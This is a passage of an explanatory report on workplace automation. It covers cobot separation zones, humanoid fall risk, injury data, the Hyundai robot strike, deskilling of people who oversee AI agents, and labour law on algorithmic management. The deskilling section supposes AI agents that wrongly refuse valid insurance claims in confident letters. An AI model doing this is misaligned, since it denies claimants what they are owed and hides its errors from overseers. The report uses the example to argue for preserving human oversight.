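A laser scanner often enforces the distance by monitoring two zones. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a set-up in which the robot slows steadily as someone crosses the outer zone and stops when they enter the inner one. If the inner zone ends at 1.3 metres and the outer one at 2.3 metres, the robot runs at half speed when the person is 1.8 metres away.

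These stops reduce output, and some are unnecessary. Himmelsbach and colleagues note that the sensors generally can't distinguish people from transport vehicles, so an arm may halt whenever a vehicle delivers parts. They propose adding thermal cameras, which could detect people up to four metres away. Better sensors would also help workers, because staff who lose time to unnecessary stops have a reason to disable the scanner.

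### Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting lets the robot touch people, but not hard enough to injure them. According to IBF Solutions, the standard distinguishes between clamping a body part, such as a hand caught against a table, and pushing one that is free to move away. It also sets separate limits on force and pressure, because a sharp corner can break the skin with a force that would be harmless from a padded arm.

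ISO's earlier specification limited the force on a clamped hand to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and allowed twice as much for a brief push. It limited the force on a clamped face to 65 newtons and allowed no contact between the face and a moving robot. A cobot that works at waist height may therefore be unsafe for an employee who bends down to pick up a dropped screw.

An employer can combine the two methods. Svarny and colleagues had a person repeatedly replace an object in a cobot's workspace. The work went fastest when the robot ran at full speed, 1 metre a second, slowed to 0.42 when the person came near, and stopped only when the person's head got too close. Their camera system was not certified for safety, so the experiment is better evidence for combining the methods than for using that equipment.

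### A robot that falls when it loses power

Most machines are safest with the power off. When an emergency stop cuts power to a factory arm, the brakes hold it still. But a walking humanoid has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so it falls when the power is cut. Boston Dynamics' Atlas is about 1.9 metres tall and weighs about 90 kilograms, so if it fell, it could seriously injure someone nearly two metres away.

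In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), Siemens engineers Ding, Cui and two colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap". A humanoid's safe state is to stand still under power, which requires working motors, sensors and balancing software. It also can't always stop at once. If a person approaches while it has a foot in the air, it has to finish the step first, and braking too hard can knock it over.

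The engineers tested a small humanoid, Unitree's G1, in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, a row of beams that a person breaks by stepping through, guarded the open side and triggered a wireless stop signal. The robot took 0.3 to 1 second to stop, and the worst-case total with detection and communication was about 1.1 seconds. Someone walking at the standard speed covers about 1.8 metres in that time, which is more than the width of the cell. That distance doesn't include the robot's own movement.

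The team also cut the robot's communications 12 times, and each time it came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging but far from proof of safety, because even if one stop in ten ended in a fall, 12 tests would all succeed more than a quarter of the time. The switches that cut power in a conventional Siemens emergency stop have an estimated 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours, but nobody has a comparable figure for the G1's balancing software.

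Researchers are working on software that predicts whether a humanoid can still stop safely and intervenes before it loses that ability. Ding and colleagues think this could reduce the risk, but point out that the software only estimates a probability and can't guarantee a safe stop. Until someone can show that a humanoid stops reliably, the sensible rule is to treat it like a fenced robot, with the fence placed beyond the distance it could fall. This removes much of the reason to buy a humanoid, which is sold mainly on its ability to work in spaces built for people.

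### Do robots make work safer?

The best evidence that robots prevent injuries comes from factories. In 2022, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues compared American local labour markets with more and less exposure to industrial robots. Markets with exposure one standard deviation higher had about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers. In German data that followed the same people over time, exposure to robots reduced the physical intensity of their jobs by 4% and disability by 5%.

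This makes sense because robots are good at dangerous jobs such as welding, heavy lifting and spray painting. But part of the fall in injury rates may come from eliminating dangerous jobs, not from making the remaining ones safer. The more exposed American areas also had more deaths related to drugs and alcohol, so a lower injury rate doesn't mean workers were better off overall.

Warehouses are different because robots there mostly take over the walking, while people still do the picking. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) describes research by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran that separates severe injuries, such as broken bones, from less severe ones. They used records from 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. Robots were associated with 40% fewer injuries that required days off work, but 77% more injuries that didn't.

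In a warehouse with 50 severe and 30 minor injuries a year, those percentages would mean 30 severe and 53 minor injuries. The total would rise from 80 to 83, although 20 fewer people would be hurt badly enough to miss work. That would probably be an improvement, but a sore wrist that doesn't require a day off can become chronic if the work never changes.

This is probably because robots removed some hazards and increased the pace of the remaining tasks. A picker who no longer walks between shelves avoids falls and collisions with forklifts, but also loses the short rest that walking gave her arms. The university reports that automation can raise productivity two- to fourfold. If a picker's productivity triples, she goes from reaching for 100 items an hour to reaching for 300, often with the same movement.

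Amazon and its critics cite figures that seem to contradict each other:

| Who counted | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | All recordable injuries in 2022 | 15% lower at robotic sites |
| Amazon | Incidents that led to time off in 2022 | 18% lower at robotic sites |
| Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions | Serious injuries in 2019 | 54% higher at robotic sites |

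Amazon's figures come from Retail Brew's *Amazon says new robots will improve safety* (2023), and the unions' from OnLabor's *Amazon's approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers*. The findings differ partly because the unions count an injury as serious if it puts someone on lighter duties, while Burtch and colleagues count it as severe only if the person misses work. The figures also cover different years, and Amazon may have improved its equipment in between. Neither Amazon's comparison nor the unions' accounts for other differences between the sites, such as the size of the goods, so the study by Burtch and colleagues deserves more weight. But that study wasn't an experiment, since Amazon chose which warehouses to automate.

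The Strategic Organizing Center's *Amazon's 'Safe' New Robot Won't Fix Its Worker Injury Problem* blames injuries on managers who raised quotas after the robots arrived. If that is right, an employer could keep the benefits of robots and avoid much of the harm by raising quotas less, rotating people between tasks and adding breaks. Better design also helps. Amazon says its Sequoia system spares workers from reaching above their heads or squatting, which matters because strains and similar disorders made up 55% of Amazon's recordable injuries in 2022.

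### The law in December 2026

In the European Union, a robot built to the ISO 10218 standards is legally presumed to meet the safety requirements they cover. The European Commission gave the 2025 versions this status under the Machinery Directive in September 2026. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces that directive on 20 January 2027.

The regulation deals more directly with robots that share space with people. Manufacturers must reduce both the risk of contact and the psychological stress of working with a machine. They must also have an outside body assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It is debatable whether this requirement covers a humanoid whose balancing software learned in a simulator but no longer changes. The requirement should cover it, because an error in that software can still injure someone.

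The United States has no federal workplace safety standard specifically for robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) relies on its general rules about guarding machines and cutting their power during maintenance, and on employers' general duty to prevent serious recognised hazards. Its technical manual has a chapter of non-binding guidance on industrial robots. American industry has adopted the revised ISO 10218 as a voluntary standard.

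Humanoid robots fall into a gap between existing standards. According to BSI, Britain's national standards body, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance themselves, and ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of moving around. ISO has a committee draft of a new standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that actively keep their balance. Novanta, a company in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so the standard is due around mid-2028. China already has a national standard for humanoids, according to Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations*.

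### Who may stop a robot?

Everyone who works near a robot should be able to stop it without asking. Losing a few minutes of production to an unnecessary stop is better than stopping too late, when someone can lose a hand. Restarting a robot is more dangerous than stopping it, because the person at the controls may not see a colleague inside the cell. At the Siemens cell, someone must therefore clear the area and reset the system by hand after every stop. An employer should also train people to stand clear of a humanoid after stopping it, since it might fall.

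Workers have some legal protection when they act on a danger. Under a 1989 EU directive, employers may not penalise workers who leave their posts because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. Workers who can't reach a supervisor may also act to prevent the harm, and are protected unless they were careless or negligent. American workers can refuse a task only in narrower circumstances, generally when they reasonably fear death or serious injury and there is no time for an inspection. Neither rule clearly protects a worker who stops a robot because it is making an odd noise.

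Productivity software can penalize such a picker even if no manager means to. If she must collect 100 items an hour and the robot is stopped twice for six minutes each time, she finishes the shift 20 items short. Quota laws like California's may help if the target left no time to work safely, but she would have to prove that it didn't. The software should automatically exclude stopped time from the hours used to calculate her quota, including when the robot stops itself.

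Some people will probably stop robots to get a rest, which may worry employers. The stop log would show whether one person stops every robot or everyone stops the same one. If everyone stops the same robot, that robot or the layout probably needs attention.

The log is also useful after a near miss, such as an arm that stops ten centimetres from someone's head. OSHA requires employers to report deaths, amputations and hospital admissions, but not near misses, so the employer usually decides whether anyone investigates. A supervisor responsible for output shouldn't investigate alone. The investigation needs an engineer who can measure the stopping time, a workers' safety representative and access to the manufacturer's data. If worn brakes had lengthened the stop from 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, as in the earlier example, the scanner's boundary would be 42 centimetres too close. Nobody would see this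 by looking at the robot, and warning the worker to be more careful wouldn't fix it.

### Hyundai and its union

Hyundai plans to use about 25,000 Atlas robots in its own and Kia's factories over the next few years, according to *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026). The company expects the first robots to start sorting parts at its plant in the US state of Georgia in 2028 and to assemble components by 2030. Hyundai's South Korean union said in January 2026 that no robot would enter the workplace without an agreement.

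In June, 92% of the members of Hyundai's South Korean union voted to authorise a strike (Stan, 2026, *Hyundai robot strike*). The union wanted a say over automation, job guarantees, higher pay and later retirement. Pearl (2026), in *A South Korean Labor Union Is in Revolt Over Robots*, interprets this as a request to reduce the harm robots cause workers, not to keep robots out. Hyundai replied that the dispute was about pay and conditions, and that its Atlas robot would start only in the United States.

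The strikes reduced Hyundai's production by about 55,200 vehicles. Under the settlement, which 61.55% of voters approved, the company will hire 500 technical workers in 2027 and 2028 (헤럴드경제 미주판's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026)). On technology, Hyundai and the union promised to be open with each other about new projects and how the company carries them out, and to work together as the industry changes (Prokerala's *Hyundai Motor, labour union tentatively reach wage agreement* (2026)). They also agreed that robotics is essential to the company's survival.

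The union therefore got a right to information but not the veto it wanted. The published terms do not cover who may stop an Atlas, how far away people must stand or whether stopped time counts against them. The union's concern about jobs is understandable, since a robot that works perfectly could still replace its members, but it could also use its new right to ask Hyundai for the stopping times and near-miss records from Georgia before any Atlas arrives in South Korea.

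## Do people lose the skills they need to oversee AI?

A claims handler can stop an AI agent from refusing valid claims only if the handler can tell which claims are valid. Handlers learned to do that by deciding claims themselves, which agents now do. Experiments give fairly good evidence that people learn less from a task when they let AI do it for them. The evidence that experienced people lose skills they already have is much weaker.

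### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in factories and cockpits, where a computer handled normal running and a person stood by for emergencies. Designers automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they couldn't automate, including taking over when something goes wrong. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner. Handling an emergency also takes more skill than normal running. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

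Skill loss can go unnoticed while the first generation of supervisors is still working. Bainbridge noted that former manual operators monitored the automated plants of the time, and that their successors would not have the same skills. Similarly, an insurer whose handlers decided claims for fifteen years before it adopted AI agents may see no trouble until those handlers retire.

Deskilling can mean that an experienced claims handler gets worse at judging claims, or that a new one never becomes good at it. The experienced handler needs occasional practice, while the new one needs something closer to an apprenticeship. A handler who has forgotten how to calculate interest by hand probably doesn't need to relearn it.

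### Do experts get worse?

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed software to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The software ran only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it was installed and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

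This change over time doesn't establish that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced adenomas did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

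The results with the software switched on also give reason for doubt. In the same later months, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below their earlier rate without it. Either the doctors had lost skill and the software made up for only half of the loss, or something about the patients or the clinics had changed.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least five millimetres was as follows:

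| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly from the first period to the last after adjustment for differences between patients. This trial had no comparison group either, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, so it could have missed a modest effect.

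Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors work without the software. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Romańczyk was surprised by the fall and attributed it partly to overreliance on AI. Perhaps the Polish doctors still had their skills but were looking less carefully. If so, the remedy is to keep people attentive rather than retrain them.

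### Do beginners learn less?

The evidence about learning is better because researchers can randomly decide who gets AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The group with the assistant did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

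The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a supervisor of coding agents most needs. The programmers without AI made more errors during the tasks (a median of three, compared with one) and had to fix them alone, which probably helped them learn.

Results also differed by how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. The participants chose these approaches themselves, so the better learners may have been more likely to ask about concepts. The quiz also came right after the tasks, and nobody needed the library for a real job.

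*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite. In the experiment, 211 students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of the AI users asked it for explanations. Those who had it write for them scored lower a week later than the other AI users.

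The results probably differ partly because the participants had different goals. Shen and Tamkin told the programmers to finish as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee. The students' task was to learn, and their pay depended on how well they did. Most offices with deadlines are more like Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

People can do worse on their own after only a few minutes of AI help. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people in total, in which some participants used AI for a series of problems and then lost access without warning. In the better-controlled of two experiments on fractions, those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. Among the AI users, those who had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints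 solved 76%. People are unlikely to forget fractions in a quarter of an hour, so this looks more like a loss of patience than of skill.

| Who took part | Result without AI | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 19 Polish endoscopists | Fewer examinations with adenomas found | Change over time |
| 13 Norwegian endoscopists | No significant change | Change over time |
| 52 programmers | Lower quiz scores | Causal, within about an hour |
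| People doing fractions or reading tasks | Fewer problems solved | Causal, within minutes |
| 211 students | Higher test scores | Causal, up to a week |

### How long the effects last

The longest follow-up among the learning experiments is 45 days, in a study of 120 students by Barcaui. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes the result: students who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test than those who had studied in the usual way. Forty-five days is long enough to rule out annoyance at losing the tool as the explanation, but it is much shorter than a career.

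None of these experiments gave people practice afterwards to see whether they caught up. The Norwegian trial comes closest, since its doctors went back to working without AI and did about as well as before. A reasonable guess is that people who once had a skill recover it fairly quickly, while those who never learned it have to start from the beginning.

The effect of AI use on skill also depends on experience. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month trial by Autor and colleagues in which some patent lawyers drafted with AI and others without it. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly, so AI may have helped some of them learn and taken the place of learning for others.

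### What managers may stop noticing

No study has measured what happens to managers' judgment after years of letting software write performance reviews and rotas. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Wu and colleagues, which Shen and Tamkin cite. AI improved people's writing on tasks that included a performance review, but the improvement did not carry over to later tasks they did without AI. They hadn't learned from the help, which is different from losing a skill they already had.

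Managers may lose knowledge of their staff before they lose any skill. A manager who writes a review from scratch has to remember what the employee did all year, and may realise that she doesn't know. If she edits a fluent AI draft instead, she can finish without realising this. A manager who makes the rota by hand also learns who looks after a parent on Thursdays and which two people shouldn't close the shop together.

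Bainbridge observed something similar in control rooms, where manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, because even an expert can't act well without knowing the plant's current state. A manager who has to corroborate a system's recommendation to dismiss someone is in much the same position, since she may know almost nothing about that person even if she is an excellent judge of people.

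Software can also make managers better. Fan describes a trial in which 968 participants practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures. A manager who asks an AI to write a difficult message misses the practice these participants got from holding difficult conversations themselves.

An employer could easily miss a decline in skill, because work done with AI still looks good. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, students on a mathematics platform later did worse on supervised tests and better on unsupervised ones when the problems were of a kind AI could easily solve. A firm that judges managers by their finished reviews is relying on work they could have done with AI, as students could on the unsupervised tests.

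### Where the next supervisors come from

Cline (2026), a lawyer who works on AI governance, points out that junior lawyers learn by drafting, researching and analysing. If agents take over that work, a firm saves money now but may have nobody in ten years who can judge an agent's draft. Surgery has already had a version of this problem. Yao cites Beane's research on surgical robots, which gave the senior surgeon control of the whole operation and left trainees with less to do. Some trainees had to find their own ways to learn.

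Each firm also has a reason to leave the training to others. After it has paid a junior for years while they learn to supervise AI, a competitor can hire them away. Fan cites early studies that found junior hiring fell at firms that adopted AI, though firms also cut junior posts for other reasons.

Employers can reply that AI may train people faster than drudgery did. In *StudentBench* (2026), an hour with an AI tutor raised scores on questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, as much as an hour with a human tutor. Chess players who trained with computers also improved, according to research Yao cites. But a junior employee who always has an agent has less reason to learn to work without one than a chess player, because tournaments ban computers.

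### What aviation does about it

Airlines have dealt with skill loss from automation for decades. Pilots regularly return to simulators to practise emergencies that most of them will never face. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration noted an increase in manual handling errors and urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed. The best-known warning is Air France flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked its speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled an aircraft they could have kept flying, and all 228 people on board died.

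Hand-flying may be the wrong model for overseeing agents, however. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues reported a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. After years of flying with automation, the pilots' manual control skills were mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew did worse on these tasks. Overseeing agents in an office relies almost entirely on mental skills of this kind.

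### Comparing the remedies

Suppose a team of ten claims handlers supervises agents full time, and each handler gets about 50 requests for approval a day.

| Remedy | Rough cost to the team | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours a week of deciding claims without agents | Half a full-time job | Bainbridge's advice and airline practice |
| Writing down a decision before seeing the agent's, on one case in ten | Under an hour a day in total | Reduces reliance on AI; effect on lasting skill unknown |
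| Half a day of simulated failures each quarter | 20 working days a year, plus preparation | Long use in aviation |
| One protected junior post | Most of a salary | No trial |
| A right to training | Depends on the training | Better for practice than for lectures |

The unaided first answer gives the most benefit for the effort, because the handler has to consider the case anyway and answering first adds about a minute. It also shows the handler and the employer how often the handler and the AI disagree. Making help slightly less convenient might have a similar effect. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for AI help more when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Asking for help may not have caused the worse performance, since people who struggle have more reason to ask.

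Bainbridge warned against making a real system fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it and do all the work themselves. Simulating failures in a separate exercise avoids this problem. The invented cases that an employer plants to test its reviewers can also serve as practice, if someone shows the reviewers afterwards what they missed.

An employer could satisfy a right to training with an annual slideshow. Bainbridge argued that people neither understand nor remember much of what they learn in a classroom without practical exercises. A right to a set number of paid hours of practice, with feedback, would be harder to satisfy with a token effort.

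All of these remedies except the junior post mainly preserve skills people already have. A junior post is expensive and nobody has tested it as a remedy, but a firm that expects to need expert supervisors in ten years needs some way to get them. The firm could reduce the cost by giving juniors real cases that agents have also handled and comparing the results.

### Which skills can lapse?

People have abandoned many skills without regret. Few accountants can add a long column of figures as quickly as their predecessors could, but their accounts are more accurate. Practice takes time away from other work, and customers may fairly object if they wait longer because a handler is practising. The argument against practice gets stronger as AI improves, because if a system makes fewer mistakes than the best human would, doing the work by hand may harm the customers whose cases people practise on.

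A useful test of whether to maintain a skill is whether people would need it to detect the system's failure or to keep working during one. Staff don't need to practise calculating interest by hand, because a second program can check the first. They don't need to practise drawing up a rota for a shop with eight staff either, because anyone could do it on paper in an hour. A hospital with 400 nurses would need people who could draw up a rota properly, because it can't close while someone repairs the software.

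Judging claims only partly passes the test. If the agents break down, the insurer can stop them and pay a few days late, so handlers don't need to work as fast as they once did. Bainbridge similarly recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. But an agent that wrongly refuses claims in polite, confident letters doesn't look broken, so somebody has to recognise that the refusals are unfair. The test is whether *anyone* needs the skill, so four handlers who keep it up might be enough for the whole firm, as long as they see a sample of everyone's cases.

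Employers have an incentive to decide that a skill is unnecessary, because dropping it saves money immediately and any resulting failure may come years later, under another manager. They should have to name the people who would notice such a failure and test them with a faulty case. If none of them spots the fault, the firm has already lost a skill it needs.

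## Who should make and enforce the rules?

Testing supervisors with faulty cases, keeping logs and giving reviewers enough time all cost money, and an employer that skips them may save money for years before anything goes wrong. Someone other than the employer may therefore have to decide which safeguards are compulsory and check that employers provide them. People mostly take one of four positions on this: rely on employers' judgement under existing law, give each worker rights over data and decisions, let workers bargain collectively, or have the state ban some practices and inspect workplaces.

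### Employers' judgement under existing law

Employers who oppose new rules argue that existing laws already cover decisions made with software. Dismissing someone because of her age is illegal in California whether a manager or a program chose her, and European laws on dismissal, safety and data protection apply whatever tool the employer uses. These employers also say they know their own work better than legislators do. New duties cost small firms proportionately more, because a business such as a bakery with 12 staff has no legal department to interpret them.

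Vague rules add to the cost, since a firm that can't tell whether a rule applies must either pay for compliance it may not need or risk a lawsuit. SB 947, for example, doesn't define "primarily". *EU Platform Work Directive*, an article by Parekh and Bell for the employers' law firm Littler, calls the duty to consult workers' representatives "onerous" and notes that many European governments had not settled what counts as a platform.

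The complaint about vagueness is fair, but clearer drafting would answer it. The argument from existing law is more convincing in Europe than in the United States, where most employers can dismiss people without giving a reason. Employers themselves don't seem to trust the tools much. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an October survey of small and medium-sized EU firms in which nearly half distrusted AI for staffing decisions. Yet 42% already used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring among their uses.

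### Rights for each worker

Individual rights apply even in workplaces without a union, and only about one in ten American employees belongs to one. California's privacy regulations give workers such rights, and Governor Newsom wanted to try them out before he would accept a law like SB 7. From 1 January 2027, larger businesses that use automated systems to decide matters such as pay, work assignments or dismissal must notify workers and explain decisions on request. In some cases they must also let workers opt out or appeal. Unlike SB 947, the regulations cover contractors.

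The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive American think tank, argues that workers will get little from the regulations. They apply only if a system replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, and the employer initially judges whether its managers are involved enough to avoid them. The employer also writes its own risk assessment and doesn't have to consult the workers the system rates. If a system makes more than four decisions a year about a worker, the employer can send her a statistical summary of how the system treated similar workers instead of explaining her case. A courier assessed by an app every day could therefore learn less about her own case than an office worker with one annual review.

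The Institute reports that the state's privacy agency can ask employers for the full risk assessment, so it overstates the problem when it says that no authority can verify employers' claims. But workers can't ask for the assessment, and the agency has to know which employers to ask.

Dubal (2025) raises a more basic objection in *Data Laws at Work*. Transparency and consent suit customers, who can go elsewhere once they know what a company does with their data, but an employee who learns the same thing still has to follow instructions or leave. Software also often judges workers by comparing them with each other, so a driver may get an accurate explanation of her low ranking and find no error to correct. Dubal's main evidence is the litigation against Uber and Ola, in which drivers won data and explanations but could not use them to achieve any systematic improvement.

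She wrote this in January 2025, before WIE International used drivers' trip records in its lawsuit over Uber's pay. But the lawsuit has not yet raised anyone's pay, and drivers needed an organisation to bring it.

### Bargaining and works councils

The Roosevelt Institute wants unions to pool these individual rights. Combining 10,000 workers' requests can show how a system rates everyone, rather than just one worker. A union could then demand terms that no employee could get alone, such as a joint committee with access to the vendor's documents, quarterly figures on outcomes, and a check for discrimination before the employer installs the system.

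An American employer might refuse to discuss these rules. Federal law requires employers to bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, but in 1981 the Supreme Court left open whether this duty covers decisions to automate. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law, held in 2024 that the duty can cover surveillance technology. No ruling settles whether it covers automated management as a whole.

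German works councils have a clearer right. As Parekh and Bell explain, the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technical equipment designed to monitor employees' conduct or performance. German courts have long applied this to any equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer bought it for. A call centre that wants software to score calls must therefore negotiate first. The council might insist that managers see scores only for whole teams, that nobody get a warning based on a score alone, and that the company delete recordings after 30 days. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision.

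This right applies when an employer can use a technology to monitor staff, whether or not the technology involves AI. In 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the company could not see what they did there. The right also requires a works council, which most small German firms don't have. On 28 January 2026 the Federal Labour Court ruled that a delivery area run purely through an app can't have its own council, because the law requires local management and control through an app doesn't count. Couriers managed almost entirely by software may therefore find it harder than office workers to get a say over that software.

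American unions have to win such limits in contracts. UPS, the parcel company, tracks its drivers by satellite, but its contract with the Teamsters union bars it from firing a driver based solely on that data unless the driver was dishonest. A fired driver can file a grievance, which may go to arbitration. The dishonesty exception weakens the clause, because a manager can call a driver dishonest for carelessly recording a delivery in the wrong place. There is little evidence on how many dismissals the clause has prevented.

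SB 947 allows such agreements by exempting an employer whose union contract both expressly waives the statute and protects employees against algorithmic management. A hospital union could, for example, give up the notice that comes with each warning in exchange for a reviewer from outside the hospital. A weak union might give up more than it gains. A court may have to decide how much protection a contract must provide for the exemption to apply.

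Employers can involve workers without making a system less productive. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the gains in productivity. BT, the British telecommunications company, had its engineers help design the software that assigns their repair jobs. The software saved money and let the engineers influence their schedules. These employers were presumably willing to listen, so the examples are weaker evidence of what happens when an employer is not. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that consultation is too weak in that case, because an employer can tell workers about a system shortly before installing it and then ignore their objections. They want collective bargaining to cover whether the employer introduces the system at all.

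### Bans and inspections

Dubal would rather have the law restrict harmful practices, as older workplace laws did, than require employers to disclose them. One of her main targets is software that sets each worker's pay individually, perhaps at the lowest amount that worker is likely to accept. A ban would protect even a driver who never asks for her data and wouldn't understand it if she received it.

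*Regulating AI at Work*, a policy brief by Adams-Prassl (Oxford, June 2026), combines bans with individual and collective rights. Most of its eight options extend measures that already exist for some workers.

| Option | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|
| Ban some monitoring, such as of bathrooms and private conversations | The Platform Work Directive's limits on data |
| Allow algorithmic management only on narrow legal grounds, and only if it is proportionate | The Directive's refusal to accept workers' consent as a justification |
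| Tell workers which systems the employer uses and how they work | The Directive's information duties |
| Tell workers' representatives too, and give them individual data if the workers agree | Spain's Workers' Statute, for general information |
| Ban automated dismissal in all circumstances | The Directive's human-decision rule |
| Give workers a right to accurate decisions based on valid methods | The GDPR's duty to keep personal data accurate |
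| Strengthen consultation of workers' representatives | German works councils' rights |
| Require an impact assessment every year | The Directive's evaluation every two years |

The second option would change the most. Employers could no longer rely on their own "legitimate interests", a common justification under the GDPR. They would have to show that the software was strictly necessary for the employment contract, that the law required it, or that it protected somebody's vital interests. A shop that uses software only because it makes better rotas would struggle to show any of these, so the rule might ban tools that staff like. The right to accurate decisions is better targeted. It would let the call centre worker challenge both the log of her calls and whether the score measures good work.

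### Same software, different rights

A courier and a warehouse picker in Turin could both lose their work because of the same rating tool, but only the courier has the Directive's rights to a human decision, written reasons and a review. In California, by contrast, SB 947 will protect the picker but not the contractor who delivers the parcels. The contractor's only protection will be the privacy regulations, which apply only if the company's managers took little real part in the decision.

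Employees in Europe can usually challenge an unfair dismissal in court, which self-employed couriers usually can't do, so the gap there is narrower than it looks. But dismissal law doesn't help the picker with a bad rota or an exhausting target. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that an employer can also set unreasonable targets while complying fully with data protection law.

The Wolters Kluwer post on the ILO's Convention No. 193 proposes using the convention as a benchmark for all workplaces. It argues that workers need explanations and reviews because software strongly influences a decision, the employer holds the power and the worker has no effective way to challenge the outcome. These conditions can also exist in work that isn't organized through an app. National courts sometimes use ILO standards to interpret their own law, even standards that don't bind them in the case. The ILO's 2011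 convention on domestic workers is also a precedent for wider influence, since it anticipated later standards for workers in general.

The post accepts that ordinary workplaces may need different rules, for instance because they already have an appeals procedure. The convention is also a weak benchmark on human review, where a benchmark would matter most, because its wording there is loose. Employers' representatives negotiated it for platforms and might have refused the same text for every workplace. It could be a useful minimum for countries with no rules, but it would add little to what the EU already promises couriers.

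The lopsided vote for Convention No. 193 is a poor guide to how many countries will ratify it. About 40 of the ILO's 187 members have ratified the domestic workers' convention in 15 years. Apparently no country had ratified Convention No. 193 by early December 2026, when Simet and Bacciarelli were still urging governments to do so.

### The politics in December 2026

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the Platform Work Directive's deadline of 2 December (Haász 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten other member states had finished consultations or published plans. Eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft (Simet and Bacciarelli). The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, had urged the federal government to produce one. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher 2026)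 reports that the Bundesrat also suggested requiring food-delivery platforms to employ couriers directly, so that a platform couldn't put a subcontractor between itself and the people its app manages.

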